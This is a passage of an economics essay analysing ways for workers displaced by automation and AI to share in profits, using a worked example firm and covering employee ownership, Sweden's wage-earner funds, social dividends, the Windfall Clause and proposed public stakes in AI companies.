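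Early information about Hyundai's robot plans may still help the union, because it can then bargain over retraining or transfers before the company buys the machines. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, reports that the new workers will go to domestic production lines, so Hyundai's Korean plants will at least gain some staff while the first robots start work in Georgia.

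The form of the bonus could make the robots more attractive. Hyundai agreed to pay each worker a certain amount, rather than pay the workforce a fixed percentage of profit. If it expects to pay similar bonuses in future, replacing a worker saves that person's bonus as well as their wage. If the example firm paid each worker a wage of 50 and a flat bonus of 10, it would gain by replacing a worker with any machine costing less than 60. If it paid the same total in bonuses as a percentage of profit, the limit would be 50, because a departing worker's bonus would pass to the others.

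The remaining workers could try to recover the departed workers' bonuses in the next negotiation, which would reduce Hyundai's saving. But they would have to bargain for that money each time. If Atlas robots raise Hyundai's profit in the 2030s, the reported agreement doesn't automatically give the workers a share.

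## Claims on profit that do not depend on having a job

The Korean bonuses, the French scheme and the share contract at the example firm all pay people for working at a particular company, so nobody would qualify if machines did all the work there.

### The example firm without workers

Suppose machines costing 30 each take over all 100 jobs at the example firm. Revenue after materials is still 6,500 and the machines cost 3,000, so profit is 3,500. The share contract would put 40% of that, or 1,400, into the bonus pool, but no workers are left to receive it, so the owners keep the full 3,500.

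Just before this point, when only one worker remains, that person gets the whole pool, about $1.4 million a year, on top of the base wage of $40,000. The owners would then gain by replacing them with any machine that cost less than about $1.44 million a year. While other workers remain, a machine must cost less than the base wage for the owners to gain, because the replaced worker's bonus goes to the others.

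Even the firm's whole profit would not replace the old payroll of 5,000, because 3,000 now goes to the machine makers. Suppose each machine costs its maker 20 a year to supply, leaving the makers a profit of 1,000. The table shows what each of the 100 former workers would receive from different claims. In the last column, competition has forced the firm to cut its prices by a quarter.

| What the former workers own | Firm's profit is 3,500 | Firm's profit falls to 1,500 |
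|---|---|---|
| A bonus that requires a job | 0 | 0 |
| 40% of the firm's shares | 14 | 6 |
| All the firm's shares | 35 | 15 |
| All the profit of the firm and the machine makers | 45 | 25 |

None of these claims restores the old pay of 50, not even the two that leave the original owners with nothing. The machines use up 2,000 worth of resources, so if the former workers produce nothing else, there is less income to divide than before. Each former worker would have to produce at least 20 elsewhere for it to be possible, in principle, to make everyone as well off as before. In the last column, customers gain 2,000 from lower prices, but a former worker with no income can't buy much even at those prices.

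### When most income goes to capital

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages tend towards the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, and the share of income that goes to workers tends towards zero. Wages themselves don't have to fall to zero, though. If the computing needed to reproduce someone's work cost 30 a year, they could still earn about 30.

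Labour's share of income can also fall for a long time without reducing total labour income. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) compares growth of 5% a year with AI to 2% without it. After ten years the faster economy is about 34% larger, so the labour share could fall from 60% to about 45% before workers as a group earned less than they would have without AI. But if the share fell to 6%, the economy would have to be ten times larger to keep workers' total earnings the same. Total labour income is also little help to people who have lost their jobs, since it goes to those who still have them.

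Whether the labour share falls to zero may depend on the speed of automation. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) models an economy in which people need a mixture of things that can't easily replace each other, so automating some tasks makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Workers' income keeps up with the economy if automation is slow, but if it is fast, too many workers crowd into the remaining tasks and almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

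Bond and Kremens calculated that American automation was too slow for capital to end up taking all the income. Their November 2024 draft relied partly on a cautious forecast of AI's effects over the following decade, and AI has improved so quickly since then that the calculation is not very reassuring. The model's treatment of saving will probably hold up better. Workers in the model are worse at investing than capitalists, so they find it hard to become owners. Cheap index funds would help workers directly and also make that outcome for capital less likely.

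### Shares in one's own employer

Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, thought workers had to become owners. In *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2014), he imagined a machine that could do a person's job and earn what that person earned. A worker who owned the machine would keep the income and gain free time, but if somebody else owned it, the worker would be looking for new work at lower pay.

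The thought experiment leaves out the cost of the machine. A worker at the example firm who rented a replacement machine for 30 and collected 50 for its work would keep 20. But the firm could rent the same machine for 30, so it would have no reason to pay the worker 50. Owning a machine that anyone can buy brings only an ordinary return on the purchase price. To earn more than that, workers would have to own something scarce, such as the patent on the machine or the brand that lets the firm keep its prices high.

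Freeman doubted that weakened unions or governments short of money would redistribute enough, so he favoured *employee ownership*, in which he included shares held in a trust, stock options, discounted share purchases and profit sharing. He pointed out that American tax breaks for Employee Stock Ownership Plans, introduced in 1974, had helped create a sector employing about 11 million people. He also cited evidence that firms with such schemes performed better on average, though some of that difference may again come from which firms choose to adopt them.

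Existing owners pay for these shares if they give them away, and workers pay for them if they accept lower wages in exchange. Workers who own shares bear the cost of a new machine in the same proportion as they receive its profit, so the sharecropping objection doesn't apply.

Workers who own shares in their firm can keep them after losing their jobs, unless they have to sell them on leaving. Suppose the example firm's workers own 40% of it, and investors value the firm at ten times its yearly profit. Each worker's holding is worth 60 before the machines arrive and 140 after they take over every job. If the firm buys back the shares at the old price when it dismisses the workers, each misses a gain of 80.

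Like a bonus, shares in the employer tie more of a worker's income to one firm. They also give workers no part of the machine makers' profits, and governments and charities have no shares for their workers to own. Freeman preferred employee ownership, but pension funds that invest across the stock market, which he also mentioned, seem to address these problems better.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

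Swedish unions wanted workers to own shares collectively. They had bargained for equal pay for similar work at every company, which held wages down at the most profitable ones and left extra profit for the owners. In 1975 the union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that larger companies issue new shares every year, worth 20% of their profit, to union-controlled funds.

If a company's yearly profit were 10% of its value, the funds would gain shares worth 2% of the company each year and would own half of it after about 35 years. The company would keep its cash, so it could still pay for new equipment. But investors who expected to lose half of their future profits, and eventually control, would have less reason to put money in.

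Individual workers would have received no shares or dividends from the funds. They would therefore have had no claim to lose if they were dismissed, but also no income from the funds to live on.

Business owners protested in large numbers, and parliament passed a much weaker law in 1983. Five regional funds bought shares on the stock market with money from a tax on profit above an allowance and from a small payroll tax. Each could hold no more than 8% of the votes in a company. The funds had to pay a 3% return after inflation into the public pension system, so they benefited pensioners in general rather than the workers whose employers had paid the tax.

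Contributions to Sweden's wage-earner funds ended in 1990. The centre-right government elected in 1991 closed the funds and put much of their money into research foundations. The funds were never large enough to test what collective ownership would do for displaced workers. Their closure shows that a later parliament can cancel such a claim, which is a serious weakness if people are meant to live on it for decades.

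### Meade's social dividend

James Meade, who proposed partnerships in which workers would hold Labour Shares, also wanted everyone to have an income from capital whether or not they worked. He suggested that the state own about half of the country's capital, leave private investors to manage it, and pay the return equally to all citizens as a *social dividend*. He called this "topsy-turvy" nationalisation because the state would receive the income without taking over the management. When post-war British governments nationalised industries, they took over the management, but compensating the old owners used up much of the income.

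People can hold this claim without ever having had a job. It also spreads risk, because a fund that owned half of both the example firm and its machine makers would receive half of their combined profit, however the companies divided it. If competition passed the gain to customers, the dividend would fall, but its recipients would pay lower prices.

The state has to acquire the shares first. If it buys them at market prices out of taxes, companies have no new reason to invest less, but one generation pays for income that mostly goes to the next. If it borrows the money instead, interest uses up much of the return.

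*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes similar "social automation funds" and cites the economist Giacomo Corneo's argument that a public fund can share out the return on capital without the damage done by very high income taxes. The argument is more convincing for a fund that already exists than for one that a government still has to build from taxes.

Alaska avoided most of this difficulty because its fund began with oil revenue. The fund has paid residents a dividend for decades, but the amounts are small and vary a lot: $3,284 a person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

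### The Windfall Clause

A company can also promise part of its profit to the public before it has any. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding commitment to donate part of any extremely large profit. The amount would depend on the company's profit as a fraction of world output:

| Profit as a fraction of world output | Part of the profit in this band that the company owes |
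|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $24 billion on the 1% band and $464 billion on the 20% band, for a total of $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit.

Such a promise costs a company little while the profit is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching that position and would then pay $488 billion a year forever. At a discount rate of roughly 10%, they valued the commitment at about $650 million in 2019. A rate of exactly 10% gives closer to $1 billion, but either sum is modest for a large company. This low cost is the main argument for signing early, since the promise would be very expensive for a company that already had the profit.

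The clause would raise little money in a boom of the present size. Samsung's chip division might earn 340 trillion won in 2026, or roughly $240 billion. If world output is $120 trillion, the division would owe about $1.2 billion under the clause, compared with about $25 billion for its workers' bonus pool.

Because the higher rates apply only to the profit within each band, a company would always gain by earning more. That avoids the sudden jump in Samsung's bonus scheme. The clause could still discourage investments that pay off only when profits are enormous, since the owners might keep only half or four-fifths of the return.

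O'Keefe and colleagues worried more about evasion through loopholes and accounting. If the $5 trillion company split into two equal firms, each would fall below the 20% band and together they would owe only about $45 billion. The contract would have to count related companies as one. It would also have to specify who spends the money, which O'Keefe and colleagues left for later research. Their broad aim was to benefit people in every country, including those who lose their jobs to AI.

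### Public stakes in AI companies

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. OpenAI described the ideas in the paper as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Including both kinds of business is sensible, because nobody knows whether the profit will go to the companies that make AI or to those that use it.

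OpenAI didn't specify where the fund's money would come from. Gardels notes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested that companies above a certain size should hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. The public would own half of such a company after about 28 years. This is close to Meidner's plan, except that the yearly issue would be based on market value rather than profit, so a company that was losing money would have to issue shares too.

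A smaller, more immediate offer followed. In *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, Deutscher (2026) described early talks about a stake worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation and reported that the deal might need an act of Congress. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the aim was for other AI companies to give similar stakes, and that the shares might go into "Trump accounts", government-backed investment accounts for children. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

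A 5% stake in OpenAI, divided among 340 million Americans, would be worth about $125 per person. If a fund held that stake and paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would receive about $6 a year. The US government already owns 9.9% of the chip maker Intel and has taken stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, but citizens receive no dividend from these holdings.

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June with the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill in the US Senate. The bill would require AI companies with yearly receipts above $200 million to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of their equity. Companies with other businesses would first have to separate them from the AI business. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value on payments to citizens and on services such as health care and housing.

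A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% payment from the fund would provide more than $1,000 a person. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But finding the cash could be difficult, because the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares. The money would have to come mainly from company dividends. A company valued at 40 times its profit earns only 2.5% of its value, so even paying out all of that profit would not cover a 5% payment.

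The press release also claims that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any fall in value. The government would not lose money it had paid in, because it would have paid nothing. But it would own half of the companies' value, so if that value fell, citizens' payments would shrink.

The bill could discourage investment paid for by selling shares. If a company sold shares to raise 100 for a data centre, it would have to issue the same number to the fund for free, so the fund would receive half of the data centre's value without contributing to its cost. The existing private owners would gain only if the data centre were worth more than 200. Borrowing or using retained profit would avoid this, because the fund would bear half of the cost through lower dividends. New companies would suffer most, since they usually have little profit to reinvest.

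Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though public support for the idea seems broad. In one survey, 69% of respondents favoured making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). President Trump has also said that making the public a partner in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

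### Who would control the fund

A public owner may want something other than profit. Sanders's bill would give the fund's votes to a seven-member commission, which the president would appoint from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. The commission would also choose directors, who could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of the company's financial interests. They might use that power to slow layoffs, which could reduce the profit available for everyone else.

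Ownership also gives the government a reason to protect the companies it is supposed to regulate. Axios pointed out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to restrict the release of the company's models. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want public stakes as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

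The bill addresses part of this problem by barring the commission from using the fund to rescue failing companies or coordinate the conduct of competitors, and by requiring it to publish its votes. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes.

Meade proposed that the government take income from its shares in companies without controlling them. This would limit political interference, though the government would still care about the companies' share prices. A government can also have some control over a company without taking half of its profit. The US government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, for example, lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. If the purpose is to support people without jobs, a diversified fund without voting rights seems the better design. The government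 could still regulate safety, since safety rules can apply to companies regardless of who owns them.

### A fund or a tax

Governments could tax profit and pay everyone an equal amount without owning any shares. If machines do all the work in the example firm, a state that owns 40% of it receives 1,400 of the 3,500 profit, and a 40% tax on the profit raises the same amount. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that, as capital's share of income in a whole economy approaches 100%, ownership of capital alone determines who is rich, and giving everyone an equal stake has the same effect on incomes as a tax that pays for a basic income.

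The equivalence lasts only if the basic income grows as fast as profit. If profit doubled and the payment stayed the same, the public's share of profit would fall from 40% to 20%. *Redistributive Policies* speculates that owners would lobby against such increases and try to hide capital or move it abroad. Sweden's experience suggests that owners would also lobby against a fund. A tax has the advantage of being able to start paying people in its first year.

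Voters without capital might not choose a high tax on it. *Growth, Income Distribution and Policy Implications of Automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, 2023) models an economy in which workers own no capital but can outvote the owners. During the transition, workers choose lower capital taxes than they want in the long run, because faster investment raises their later wages and transfers. In the main example, automation makes workers 26.1% better off and owners 84.5%. With fixed taxes, the gains are 24.6% and 57.7%. A policy chosen entirely for workers' benefit therefore helps owners much more than workers. Since workers can't own capital in this model, it doesn't test whether a public fund would serve them better.

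Bond and Kremens also favour taxing capital income to pay for a basic income. In their model, both that tax and deliberately slowing automation reduce growth, but the tax does more to offset the harm to workers.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* lists several American tax proposals from 2026, including a charge on each *token*, the small unit of text AI companies use to measure usage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models. One objection to a token charge is that companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. Another is that the price per token has been falling by a factor of about 200 a year, so a fixed charge set at 1% of the current price would be twice the price a year later. A percentage of revenue avoids both problems, but a company would owe it even when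 it made no profit.

*Redistributive Policies* concludes that a token tax could reduce inequality only briefly, whereas the effect of a tax on all capital income would last longer.

### Profits booked abroad

Most countries will rent AI from companies abroad. If the example firm's machine makers are foreign, the 3,000 it pays them leaves the country. The government can tax the 3,500 the firm keeps, but competition may reduce that amount while the foreign payments continue.

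*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models this case with Britain in mind. Foreign companies collect AI licence fees worth about an eighth of the country's output and spend part of the money buying businesses there, until they own about 70% of its capital. Taxes on corporate profit, robots and computing largely miss the fees. To reach them, a tax has to be levied where the customer is, either on the sales or on the payment as it crosses the border. At the example firm, a 20% tax on such payments would raise 600, unless the makers could raise their prices in response.

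A wealth tax works much better in a country where the owners of the AI companies live, because a country that imports AI can tax its own residents but not the foreign owners.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund, a public fund that would help build the machines and share the wealth they create. A stake in British data centres would bring in some of the income from physical equipment, but not the licence fees for foreign AI models, which are the larger and more durable gain in the simulation. To receive part of those fees, the fund would have to buy shares in the foreign companies at prices that already include the profits investors expect.

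The American proposals would pay only Americans. If OpenAI's software replaced the 100 workers at a firm in Britain or Korea, those workers would receive nothing from a US fund, even one that owned half of OpenAI. The Windfall Clause could pay them because a company can promise money to people in any country, but it would raise little until a company's annual profit passed 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion.
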